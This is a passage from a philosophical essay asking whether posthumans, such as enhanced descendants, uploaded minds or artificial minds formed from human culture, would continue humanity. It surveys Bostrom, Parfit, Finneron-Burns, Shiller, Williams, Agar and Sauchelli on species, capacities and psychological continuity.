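# Would Posthumans Continue Human Agency and Understanding?

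## What it would mean for posthumans to continue us

Posthumans are hypothetical beings who descend from humans but no longer share the human condition in some basic respect, such as how long they live, how well they think or what they can feel. Philosophers, futurists and science-fiction writers have discussed them for decades, mostly asking whether they are possible and whether people should try to create or become them. A different question is whether posthumans would carry on what humans have been and done, or simply come later.

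Suppose that in the year 3000 Earth's inhabitants know how matter gives rise to experience, why there is a universe at all, and much else that no present language has words for. Nobody alive today could follow their work, even with years of teaching. Some people would look forward to this with pride, as parents are proud of a child who goes further than they did. Others would see little in it for us, since we would not be the ones who found the answers. Both groups could agree on all of these details, which leave out how the people of the year 3000 relate to us.

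### Posthumans and other successors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) offers one of the most widely used definitions. It defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. Bostrom considers three such capacities: healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. An otherwise ordinary woman who remained vigorous until the age of 500 would qualify. Bostrom's own example is a more extensively enhanced posthuman who celebrates a 170th birthday, speaks a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts no unaugmented human could have, and listens to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak. He concedes that it is hard to imagine much beyond this. *Transhumanist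 Values*, also by Bostrom, compares our position to that of chimpanzees, who cannot grasp human ambitions or philosophy.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, had earlier made this failure of imagination central to the subject. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would be able to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might join themselves to machines through very close interfaces, or biologists might improve the human brain. Greater minds could then create still greater ones, ever faster, until all existing models of the future became useless. Vinge called this point the Singularity, and the only comparison he could find was the rise of humankind among the animals. Speed alone would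 not explain so large a break, because a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would probably not arrive at a single human insight. Vinge thought that "strong" superhumanity would differ from us in some comparable way.

These two pictures are not quite consistent. Bostrom measures posthumans on scales we already have, but Vinge's posthumans might not be measurable on them. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, David Roden (2013) defines posthumans by their independence from the human social and technical network, and adds that they might have capacities for which we have no concepts and lack others that we prize. It therefore seems wise to keep improvement out of the definition. A posthuman is a being descended from humans, by birth or by technology, whose capacities or way of life put it outside what we now call human. This definition includes descent because Bostrom's wording, which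 has no condition on ancestry, would also cover a sufficiently intelligent alien.

For literary and cultural theorists, posthumanism is a criticism of an older picture of human beings as autonomous, rational and sharply distinct from animals and machines. On some versions of it, people alive today are already posthuman. Bostrom notes that N. Katherine Hayles, a leading figure in that tradition, uses a completely different concept of the posthuman. The question of who comes after us concerns posthumans in the futurists' sense.

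A successor is any being or population that comes after present humans and takes their place, whether or not it continues them. A continuation is a successor that stands to us in whatever relation makes its future ours in the sense that matters. The definition deliberately leaves that relation open because philosophers disagree about what it is. A lineage is a series of minds or populations, each of which produced the next. Later members of a lineage do not necessarily continue earlier ones. Our own lineage includes fish, for example, but hardly anyone thinks we continue them in the sense that matters.

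### Identity, what matters, and what is good

Someone who asks whether posthumans would still be "us" may be asking whether they would be identical with us, whether they would be related to us in the way that matters, or whether it would be good for them to exist. Writers on the subject often shift from one of these questions to another.

Identity here means numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing rather than being exactly alike. Two new coins may be exactly alike, but they are still two coins. One thing can also change almost beyond recognition and remain the same thing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) gives the example of a fifty-year-old woman who has little in common with a certain ten-year-old girl, though we may judge without hesitation that they are the same person. People often blur this distinction in ordinary speech. When friends say that Baffles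 is "a different person" since she lost her memory, they mean that she has become a different sort of person, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out, assumes that she still exists. The complaint that posthumans would be "different people" from us is ambiguous in the same way.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit challenged the assumption that when I care about my own future, what matters is that the person in it will be me. In one of his imaginary cases (Parfit 1987), a scanner makes an exact Replica of a man without destroying the original. The man then learns that he is about to die. His Replica tells him not to worry, since the Replica will take up his life, look after his children and write the book he has planned. The two are plainly not one person, since they are talking to each other, but Parfit held that the dying man's prospect is about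 as good as ordinary survival.

Many readers find that hard to believe, and the other case is a stronger challenge to them. *The Indeterminacy of Identity* (Parfit 1993) starts with a man whose surgeons destroy one half of his brain and successfully move the other half into an empty skull. On any plausible view, Parfit thought, the man survives. In a second version, the surgeons save both halves and put each in its own skull, and two people wake up. The man cannot be identical with both, because one person is not two. But his relation to each of them is intrinsically the same as his relation to the lone survivor in the first version, and the only difference is that there is now a second survivor. So the relation that matters can hold without identity. Opponents of the argument include Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks, who have both defended the importance of identity. Much depends on whether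 a relation can lose its importance merely because somebody else also stands in it.

Identity can also last without most of what we want from survival. Some philosophers hold that each of us is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. If they are right, a patient in an irreversible vegetative state is numerically the same being who once taught physics or raised a family, yet very little of what she wanted from survival is left. Vinge worried about a less extreme case. He thought a mind that lives indefinitely has to grow or it comes to resemble a repeating tape, and he wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown vast enough could have with the soul it once was. Identity may well be intact in this case, since the being was there all along, but it is unclear whether the early self should regard the later one's triumphs as its own.

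Whether a posthuman's life would be good is a separate question from whether it would continue ours. Bostrom compares the composer Joseph Haydn with an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs. Even if Bloggs, by his own standards, judges Haydn's life better, turning into Haydn might not be good for Bloggs, who would lose his memories, goals and whole personality, and would probably cease to exist. Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman need not be like this, because a person could gain new capacities gradually while keeping old memories and attachments, much as a child does when growing up. This is a fair reply for people who themselves change, but it offers less to people who will be dead by the time others bear or build their posthuman successors. The successors' happiness could be real without belonging to the people they succeeded, just as Haydn's happiness does not belong to Bloggs.

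Continuing us in the sense that matters also does not guarantee a good outcome. Our great-grandchildren might remember us, honour us, and keep our institutions going, but use those institutions to run a cruel empire. That future would still be a continuation of us, which is part of why it would be shameful.

### Four cases

Imagining four kinds of successor helps keep these issues apart. One kind is enhanced biological descendants, people born to human ancestors in more or less the usual way but altered by technology over generations until they are well beyond us. Andrea Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, describes a similar case in which environmental damage leads our descendants to develop heritable traits that future biologists would rightly treat as marking a new species. These descendants still speak some of our languages and enjoy our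 books, and Sauchelli suspects that many people would not call this our extinction.

Uploaded minds are another case. A computer takes over the organisation of a particular person's brain, by copying it or replacing it piece by piece, and the result seems to remember that person's life. Unlike uploads, artificial minds formed from human culture have no particular person as their original. They learned to think from what humans as a whole had written and made. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, records the hopeful view that such machines could carry the human legacy beyond the Earth even if biological humans die. All of these successors descend from us in what Roden calls the wide sense, which includes technological as well as biological ancestry. He adds that such descent does not make a being human, or better than human.

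The remaining case is an unrelated species that shares our values. In this scenario, humans have died out and explorers from a distant planet settle on Earth. By coincidence, they prize honesty, love their children, laugh at pomposity and want to know how the world works. They take our place, so they are successors, but they are not posthumans because nothing connects them to us. If sharing our values were enough, these strangers would continue us better than an artificial mind that learned everything from human books but cares about none of what we value. People who find that result absurd must think that history matters too, and they need to explain how.

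### One person and one population

Some posthumans might be numerically identical with some of us, if people alive today were uploaded or enhanced. A posthuman born in 2900 would not be identical with any of us, but neither are our grandchildren, and nobody thinks humanity ended when the last person born in the eighteenth century died. If identity is relevant to later generations at all, it must be the identity of a population, which persists as its members are replaced.

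In *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume used a republic as his model of something that persists while its parts change. Its citizens are succeeded by others who carry on the same republic, and its laws and constitution may change too. If a republic can survive the gradual replacement of everyone and everything in it, perhaps humanity could continue through posthumans in the same way.

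Hume himself would have discouraged relying on this comparison. He thought we ascribe identity to changing things because the mind passes so easily along a series of related objects that it mistakes them for one object. We make this mistake more readily when the change is slow, or when the old object is gone before the new one appears. When a brick church falls down and the parish rebuilds it in stone to a modern design, people call it the same church, though the two buildings share only their relation to the parishioners. Hume observed that people do this more readily because they never see both buildings at once. Similarly, we might well be quicker to call artificial minds "humanity" if they appeared after our extinction than if the same minds lived alongside us, and quicker to accept a transition that took ten thousand years than one that took ten, though neither difference obviously bears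 on whether those minds continue us.

Some philosophers treat the identity of groups as real. Giulia Lasagni's *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* describes a debate between those who think a group lasts only while it keeps the same members and those who look instead to the continuity of its structure. If a group had to keep the same members, present humanity would be a different group from the humanity of 1850, so anyone who wants humanity to last needs something closer to the structural view. Kit Fine's *The Identity of Social Groups* (2020) offers such a view. On Fine's theory, a family is a single object that takes different forms at different times. At each moment it consists of particular people related as spouses or as parents and children, and it survives the arrival of new members because it was never just the collection of old ones.

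This gives population identity a reasonable basis, but it does not settle which population we should care about. Fine allows for many such wholes. One may include all and only members of *Homo sapiens*, another may also include any enhanced descendants, and a third may extend to machines. Groups also divide, as churches and political parties do, and two successor populations might have equal claims to be the original. Even if we knew everything about which structures survive, we would still have to decide which population to count as the continuing one. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) makes this point about artificial systems, where structural continuity need not determine which descendant counts as the continuing entity.

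Philosophers disagree about what continuing us requires. Some say it depends on the species or the living body. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, includes human bodies in the meaning of "humanity", a view Sauchelli disputes. Others point to capacities such as reason and language, which a successor might have without a human body. For those who follow Parfit, what matters is Relation R, a set of psychological links that could run through a long chain of changing minds. Another view emphasizes values and passions, and the strangers from the distant planet qualify most easily on this view. One could also hold that successors continue us as agents if they respond to reasons as we do, even where those reasons lead them to reject our conclusions. A last option is that they continue us by taking up a project we began, above all the attempt to understand the world.

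## Humanity as a species, a body or a set of capacities

The species view, which is the most literal, holds that humanity lasts exactly as long as *Homo sapiens* does. Dictionaries define humanity as all living human beings taken together, and biologists declare a species extinct when its last member dies. On this view, beings of any other species might come after us but would not continue us, however intelligent they were or however fondly they remembered us.

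The view that humanity is a species is simple to apply to a sudden catastrophe but harder to apply to slow change, because no animal belongs to a different species from its own parents. According to *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (2024), a paper in *Bioethics*, radical genetic enhancement may speed up our conversion into a new species. On a strict species view, that conversion would be human extinction, even if nobody died early and every child grew up with loving parents.

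### Three cases in which humans survive

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, tests the species view with cases in which humans survive but something important seems to have ended. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. People who worry about human extinction would hardly be reassured by a few happy survivors, though a classical total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by total well-being, would think them better than none. Finneron-Burns concludes that the mere presence of humans is not what people who worry about extinction want to protect.

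In the Stupid Virus case, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. The victims are still *Homo sapiens*, but they have no complex language, art, music or science. If humanity has ended in this case, it must consist partly of certain human capacities. In Hell on Earth, people keep their abilities but all live wretched lives, perhaps because of a climate disaster or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would deny that humanity had survived this either. She uses the case to show that flourishing could be part of what humanity is or only part of what makes it worth preserving.

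The ambiguity matters. If flourishing is part of what humanity is, humanity would go extinct when a monstrous government took power and come back into existence when people overthrew it three hundred years later. It is more natural to say that humanity suffered for three hundred years. Last Man Standing is open to a similar doubt, since the two survivors still look like a remnant of humanity, though a pitiful one. The Stupid Virus seems the most convincing case because it removes what humans do rather than their flourishing.

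All three cases involve humans who lack something else. They can therefore show that human survival is not enough for humanity to continue, but not that it is unnecessary. Showing that would require a case in which the successor has everything else but is not human.

### Capacities without humans

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord both think that such a successor could continue us. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". He saw no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. He thought it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants could no longer interbreed with people like us, and that it might be very desirable, depending on what they became. Ord's reason, in *The Precipice* (2020), is that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons and can decide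 to do what is best. If we somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents, he wants the word "humanity" to include them.

These definitions differ more than they seem to. If humans died out and, fifty million years later, the descendants of crows built cities and did physics, they would be intelligent life that originated on Earth. Bostrom's wording appears to cover them, but Ord's does not, because we would not have given rise to them. A brilliant machine that was indifferent to moral reasons would also satisfy Bostrom's wording and fail Ord's. Neither definition covers the strangers from a distant planet, even though they are intelligent and, since they share our values, presumably moral, because both definitions require a certain history as well as certain capacities.

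Humanity may be more than a species or a set of capacities. Johann Frick, whose work Finneron-Burns discusses, imagines successive human generations that each have to start from scratch because they don't know that any earlier generation existed. These people belong to our species and have all our capacities, yet Frick thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Since the species and its capacities remain, the loss comes from the missing connection between generations.

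If capacities and the right history are enough, uploads or artificial minds could carry humanity on by themselves. Finneron-Burns describes such machines as cultured, scientifically productive and emotional, with longer lives than ours and more free time. She argues that because human extinction is almost certain eventually, people who care only about reason, art, science and flourishing should perhaps worry less about delaying it and more about having conscious machines ready to take over.

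Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes further and argues that we should bring about our own extinction. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices and frailties such as cruelty and ageing. He also relies on the Future Beneficence Principle, which holds that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice on our part, even if this changes who those generations are.

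Shiller defends the principle by comparing it with one that most people already accept: we should not take a small benefit for ourselves if it does far greater harm to future generations. It would be wrong to keep heating the planet for profit. But our choice about the climate affects who will be born. The people who suffer from it would not otherwise have existed, so we cannot say that we made them worse off. The wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. Shiller thinks that if this is a reason against making the future worse, it is hard to deny that we have a similar reason to make it better.

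The rest of Shiller's argument is about resources. Human lives fall well short of the best possible lives, and land, energy and materials are finite. Once artificial creatures could live much better lives on the same resources, the good and decent thing would be to let humanity die out and leave the resources to them. Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company.

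Shiller argues against improving human beings instead of replacing them, because our bodies were not built to be easy to repair and even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. To those who feel that imperfection gives human life its depth, he replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had just the right number. To those who value humanity for the sake of diversity, he says that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. Letting some humans remain is quite a large concession, because it makes the argument less about ending humanity than about who should get most of the planet.

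Shiller's conclusion does not follow from the capacities view alone, nor does it depend on that view. His argument rests on how well the successors would live, so it would support handing the Earth to happy strangers as readily as to our own creations. Someone can also believe that artificial minds would continue humanity without thinking that humans ought to make way for them, just as parents can hope that their children will carry on the family without feeling obliged to die early. Shiller accepts that sceptics may treat the argument as a reductio, rejecting one of its assumptions because they find the conclusion so implausible. They could deny that we can create or recognise artificial minds, that anything could replace what is valuable in us, or that we owe much to future generations.

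### Human bodies and loyalty to the species

Finneron-Burns prefers to reject the idea that capacities are enough. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity ends in all three of her cases, and also if uploads or artificial intelligence replace us, even if they can do everything we can. A future with intelligent life but no humans is then no better than human extinction. She recognises that anyone who includes bodies in the definition has to explain why they matter, and she turns to the British philosopher Bernard Williams to do so.

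Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings could matter a lot or a little. He thinks many Renaissance writers, who considered human beings especially important in the scheme of things, made the same mistake as some modern people, who conclude from the size of the universe that we hardly matter. In his view, human activities can be important only from some creature's point of view, and from ours they are very important. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking how rational or self-aware each of them is.

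Critics call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism. Peter Singer, the best known of them, would judge how serious each creature's death is by that individual's self-awareness, rationality and similar properties. Williams asks why those properties should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, being human should count too, because we also value that. If they count because a world that contains them is simply better, that is the idea of cosmic importance in another form. Singer, a utilitarian, answers that suffering is what ultimately matters, as it would to an impartial observer who took on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought that anyone who really took on all that suffering, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet.

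Williams's essay ends by imagining benevolent aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They understand our history, and they may conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until somebody removes us. Some humans might agree and collaborate with them on principle. Others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be drawing on loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea we already have but seldom put into words because no other creature on Earth can argue with us about it. He leaves readers with the question "Which side are you on?" Shiller reasons much as these aliens might, and he groups attachment to our species with biases in favour of one's own sex or race, a comparison Williams rejects.

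Julian Savulescu, an ethicist who thinks we would have duties to posthumans, has criticised Williams on two points. Williams had noticed that racists, when pressed, usually invent further reasons about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. Savulescu replied that a racist could also appeal to race without further support. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, and never claimed that the difference proves species loyalty innocent. Savulescu also objected that one can value rationality or the relief of suffering without believing in a cosmic order. Grau grants that people may simply value rationality, but adds that such values then have no firmer foundation than loyalty to humanity. This seems right, but it helps Finneron-Burns less than she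 needs, because it means that people who feel this loyalty are not making a mistake but gives others no reason to feel it.

Loyalty to humanity also leaves open who belongs to the group. Unlike Williams's aliens, who arrive with no shared history with us, generations of enhanced descendants would have grown up in human families. Their parents might find it bizarre to side with *Homo sapiens* against their own children.

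Sauchelli doubts that felt kinship is an adequate basis for rational choices, such as which policies to adopt. It may matter to us that human bodies are the ones achieving things, but this can guide such choices only if there is a sufficiently strong reason why it should matter. Williams would have resisted part of that demand, because he thought that no authority outside human life could judge our values. But he accepted that people can argue about the merits of group loyalties, and he knew about the lies and violence that have gone with them. Finneron-Burns therefore still needs to explain why human bodies, as opposed to human families, cultures or projects, deserve loyalty.

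### Agar and the values local to our species

The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives a more specific account of what we stand to lose. He accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010) defines as improving human attributes and abilities far beyond what is possible today. His position rests on what he calls species-relativism, the idea that members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of life that have no value for members of another.

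Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a blog post on Agar's book *Humanity's End*, reconstructs Agar's argument. On its reading, humans should pursue policies that promote or honour their values. Radical enhancement may create beings who no longer belong to our species, and whose lives may lack value from a human perspective. So humans should not pursue radical enhancement. To get from "may" to "should not", Agar relies on a precautionary principle, on which even a small chance of a particularly bad outcome can rule out a policy. The post objects that such principles are empty until someone specifies which outcomes are bad enough, how strong the evidence must be and what the remedy is. It also questions why the line between species should matter so much morally.

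Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, writes that there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but that his particular values make it imprudent for him to become either. We care about Jane Austen's novels because of what they tell us about human beings, and about the distinctively human ways in which we relate to the people closest to us. Agar thinks many such goods depend on human-level capacities, so a person who left those capacities behind would lose the goods too. When the philosopher John Danaher suggested that a gradual transition might avoid the loss, Agar replied that dementia is worth preventing even when it comes on slowly.

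The comparison with dementia is effective against the idea that slow changes must be harmless. But it is a problem for species-relativism, because people with dementia remain human throughout. They lose a level of ability and the attachments that depend on it. If the danger of radical enhancement is the same loss, then leaving the species is not itself the harm, and a posthuman who still loved Austen would have avoided it.

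Bostrom thinks that our values already include things beyond present human capacities. In *Human vs. Posthuman* (2007), an exchange of letters with Agar, he observes that we want to avoid cancer and other lethal diseases, and that this is still desirable at seventy. Without such diseases, if other causes of death stayed constant, people would live for about a thousand years. For less familiar goods, Bostrom appeals to David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you, roughly, if you would desire to desire it when you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. A posthuman symphony might well be a value for us in this sense.

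Agar replies that Lewis was trying to describe the values we have now, with the abilities we have now. A drunk woman may say that she wants to drive home, but she does not really value it, since a vivid awareness of the dangers would change her mind. It is irrelevant that a perfectly rational being might drive faultlessly when drunk. Agar says that the tastes of posthumans are likewise irrelevant to what is musically valuable for humans. He compares anyone who gives up human experiences for posthuman ones to someone who buys a house without seeing it.

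Bostrom seems to have the stronger argument about health, and Agar concedes in a 2014 letter that his case about lost human goods gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. Agar's case is stronger where the goods are unfamiliar to us. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, takes him to be defending a kind of evaluative conservatism, the view that we should have some preference for the values in our current way of life even if a change promises significant goods. This is a sensible attitude for living people to take towards their own futures, but it is less clear how it applies to later generations. Agar accepts that children born into a posthuman society would not experience the disruption he fears, though he defends parents who would rather have human children than children who might consider them contemptibly primitive.

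Agar does not define humanity. If we still used his local values as a test of continuation, the strangers from the distant planet might do well. They laugh at pomposity and love their children, so they could probably enjoy *Pride and Prejudice*. Our own radically enhanced great-grandchildren might find little in it to interest them.

### Who "we" are

Finneron-Burns bases her definition on what we value in humanity. Sauchelli instead starts from what sort of thing each of us is, assuming that "humanity", "we" and "us" all refer to the same beings. We care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is *our* survival, so a theory of what we are should also imply what would count as our extinction.

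One such theory is animalism, which holds that each of us is a human organism. On some versions we have to be living organisms, so we cease to exist when we die, while on others we can continue for a while as corpses. An organism can survive replacing its matter many times, provided that its internal organisation is continuous enough. The main alternative, the psychological approach, holds that we are minds or selves, and it draws much of its support from Parfit's work. The vegetative patient and the brain transplants both suggest that a mind can be separated from its organism, in which case they are different things.

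If we are essentially members of *Homo sapiens*, we cannot survive as members of another species. The arrival of the new species in Sauchelli's environmental example would then be our extinction, a conclusion many people would probably reject. To accommodate such descendants, Sauchelli introduces a disjunctive property called H, which a being has if it either belongs to *Homo sapiens* or is any other kind of biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. Being properly related involves ancestry and may also involve culture, in which case a new species would have to retain the ability to appreciate and develop what we have made.

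Animalists can use H to amend their theory. On the amended view, H-animalism, to be one of us is to be a living organism of some species properly related to ours, perhaps one that still walks on two legs, uses tools and language, lives in complex societies and passes on a culture. Sauchelli leaves open whether this is plausible, because such an open-ended property may not be able to determine our nature. A list of alternatives can describe who we want to include without explaining what they have in common.

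H-animalism also has an awkward implication for gradual change. Suppose the environment suddenly deteriorates, and people can keep their brains working only by slowly replacing the rest of their bodies with non-biological material, until only the upper parts of their brains or their nervous systems are left. They might even intend to return to biological bodies later. Sauchelli argues that the change in biological organisation is so great that the original organisms do not survive it. H-animalists must then say that humanity has gone extinct, even though the procedure worked perfectly and everyone woke up remembering their own lives. Many people concerned about extinction would disagree, and Sauchelli thinks they would do better to adopt some form of the psychological approach.

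That approach also has difficulties with H. Bostrom and others believe that people could survive as uploads, which are not organisms, so they cannot consistently define our extinction as the end of everything that has H. Supporters of the psychological approach who think the necessary mental states require biology could amend H to include having a suitable nervous system, a version Sauchelli calls H\*. But the nervous system would then matter only because it supports a mind. If something else could support the same mind, H\* would pick out the wrong group.

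Whether a superintelligent machine could be one of us depends on which of these views is right. Animalists and H-animalists have to say no unless the machine is biological. On the psychological approach, the answer depends on what minds require. If they need an organic brain, only a biological or hybrid system could qualify. On functionalist theories, mental states depend on how a system works rather than on what it is made of. Sauchelli concludes that an artificial system may count as one of us if functionalism is true and the system has whatever is crucial to our own existence, such as consciousness and continuity between its mental states. In that case, the death of every *Homo sapiens* would not necessarily be our extinction, although it might still be a catastrophe. Sauchelli doubts that any actual AI qualifies, mainly because digital systems may be unable to have the relevant kind of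 consciousness.

The functionalist result is probably too generous. If consciousness and mental continuity make a machine one of us, they should also make the strangers from the distant planet part of us, since they have both, even though they have never heard of us. Sauchelli treats "us" as you, me and everyone else added together, rather than as a structured group like a family or a nation. That is reasonable for asking what kind of thing each of us is, but a population also has a history, and something can be of our kind without having any part in that history.

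### Verdicts on the four cases

The table applies these views to the four kinds of successor, assuming that the enhanced descendants have become a new species and that all four kinds are intelligent. "Yes" means that the successors would count as humanity, or as some of us.

| View | Enhanced descendants | Uploaded minds | Artificial minds formed from human culture | Unrelated species with our values |
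|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* only | No | No | No | No |
| Finneron-Burns: human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Bostrom: Earth-originating intelligent life | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ord: humans and the moral agents we give rise to | Yes, if moral agents | Yes, if moral agents | Yes, if moral agents | No |
| H-animalism | Yes, if properly related | No | No | No |
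| Psychological approach with functionalism | Yes | Yes, if they have the right mental states | Yes, if they have the right mental states | Yes, by the same reasoning |

The "probably not" reflects some uncertainty in Finneron-Burns's position. She excludes other species because they are not our own kind, and that reason ought to exclude any new species descended from us. But she observes that most scholars of existential risk would presumably see nothing especially bad in humans evolving into another species of *Homo*, and the kinship she appeals to could easily extend to such descendants.

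None of these views distinguishes uploads from artificial minds formed from human culture. Yet most of us would see a great difference between a machine that remembered being our mother and one that had merely read everything her generation wrote. The difference lies in how each machine is connected to a particular earlier mind, since the two might be the same kind of thing, running on identical hardware and equally intelligent.

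## Psychological continuity along a chain of minds

On the psychological approach that Sauchelli prefers, the machine that remembers being our mother differs from the one that has only read her generation's books because most of what is in the first machine's mind came from hers. Parfit gave the most detailed account of such links in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He was writing about individual people, but he described the links only in terms of mental states and how some produce others, so we can also try applying his account to a series of different minds.

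### Connectedness, continuity and Relation R

Parfit started from John Locke's suggestion that someone living now is the same person as someone in the past only if she can remember having that person's experiences. Taken literally, this means that no one can forget anything they have done. But Parfit could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, even though he had put it on. He repaired Locke's view by adding links other than memory and by letting the links form chains.

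A direct psychological connection holds between an experience and a later memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, or between earlier and later expressions of a lasting belief, desire or trait. Psychological connectedness consists of such connections. It comes in degrees, since there might be several thousand connections between a person today and a person yesterday, or only one. Parfit thought nobody could say precisely how many are enough, but he proposed that there are enough for connectedness to be strong if the number over a day is at least half the number that hold, every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

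A woman of sixty is strongly connected to herself yesterday, and each earlier day of her life is strongly connected to the day before it, but she has only a few direct connections to herself at twenty. Strong connectedness therefore does not carry over from one end of a chain to the other, whereas continuity does. Identity also carries over, so Parfit thought that, of the two, only continuity could be a criterion of identity. He still considered connectedness more important, both in theory and in practice. Parfit (1973) wrote that the identity of people over time is all-or-nothing only in its logic, but has degrees in its nature.

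Relation R is psychological connectedness, continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. Parfit distinguished three views of which causes are the right kind. The narrow view requires the normal cause, which for memory includes the survival of the brain. The wide view accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause. Suppose a climber hears her companion shout something just before a fall knocks her unconscious. He later tells her what he shouted, and years afterwards she seems to remember hearing it. Her apparent memory comes from his telling her, so on the narrow view she does not remember the shout.

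Parfit held that psychological continuity matters for our concern about the future, whatever causes it. If artificial eyes gave blind people the same visual experiences as natural ones, that would be as good as seeing, whether or not we called it seeing. Similarly, a treatment that usually fails is as good as a reliable one for a patient it cures. He considered the wish to keep one's original brain understandable but not very important, like the wish to keep one's own wedding ring instead of an exact copy. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, note that Parfit first called being destroyed and replicated "about as good" as ordinary survival and later dropped the "about".

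### Why identity may not be what matters

In ordinary life, Relation R and identity go together. To separate them, Parfit used a case in which surgeons transplant both halves of a man's brain and two people wake up. His 1971 article *Personal Identity* considers how to describe what happens to the man. Parfit answers the suggestion that he does not survive by asking, "How could a double success be a failure?" The suggestion that he survives as only one of the two people also fails, because the halves are exactly alike and nothing could make him one person rather than the other.

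The remaining suggestion is that he survives as both, which Parfit did not find absurd. He imagined a student who can disconnect the two halves of her brain during a mathematics exam, work on a different calculation with each, and then reunite her mind to write out the better answer. We would say that one person did both calculations. But the two people who exist after the operation might live on opposite sides of the world and not recognise each other if they met, and it would be intolerable to deny that they were different people. We could say that together they make up the original man, as three crowns make up the Pope's crown. But if they fought a duel, we would have to ask whether two people were fighting or three, counting the original man.

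Parfit's solution was to stop describing the case in terms of identity, since the man has what matters in survival either way. Regarding the operation as death would be like regarding it as death to take a drug that could double one's remaining years. After the operation, the extra years would run side by side, but there would still be years to come.

David Lewis wanted to keep both Parfit's view that Relation R is what matters and the common-sense view that identity is. He proposed that there were two people all along, Left and Right, who shared a body and a mind until the operation. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares them to roads that share a stretch and then fork. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, replied that the two relations still differ. Before the operation, Left's present state is R-related to Right's later life, so if Relation R is what matters in Left's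 survival, Left has what matters with respect to someone else's future. Lewis can point out that the present state and that later life belong to one person, but that person is Right.

The reply seems correct, and it matters for lineages because identity is one-to-one, while minds in a lineage usually have several predecessors and several successors. A child learns from two parents and a dozen teachers, all of whom may have taught other children as well. Parfit's imaginary cases partly resemble this. The lecture notes *Parfit on Identity and Continuity* list people who fuse with each other, people who both divide and join, and immortal bodies with shifting personalities.

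### Links between different minds

Copied memories are the clearest candidates for links between minds. In one of Parfit's cases, surgeons give Jane copies of some of Paul's memory traces, and she then seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, which Paul did see. Parfit calls Jane's state a quasi-memory, which is like a memory except that the person who has it need not be the person who had the experience. Jane knows, from the inside, part of what it was like to be Paul that day. A few quasi-memories do not make her Paul, but uploads would have nearly all of someone's memories as quasi-memories.

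Taught skills and adopted intentions are less clear cases. When masons finish a cathedral to a dead architect's plan, his intention has led to the act he intended, but only because other people made it their own. Parfit sometimes took sleeping pills that erased his memory of the last part of the evening, and he once found a letter under his razor, in his own hand, telling him of a decision he didn't remember making. He thought that on such evenings he had to communicate with himself as if with another person, because the direct connection was missing. Still, the letter did pass his decision on to him the next morning. If any cause of psychological continuity will do, it is hard to see why a letter should not count, even when the reader is the writer's granddaughter.

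Records can preserve a surprising amount of how a person thinks. Karpus and Strasser describe how researchers further trained the language model GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his consent. Experts had difficulty telling its answers to philosophical questions from his, and non-philosophers did no better than chance. Dennett suggested that such replicas are counterfeits, but Karpus and Strasser think some could extend a person to a degree without being identical with that person. The experiment only partly supports their view. The model reproduced Dennett's opinions and style well enough to mislead readers, but these are a small share of the connections on Parfit's list.

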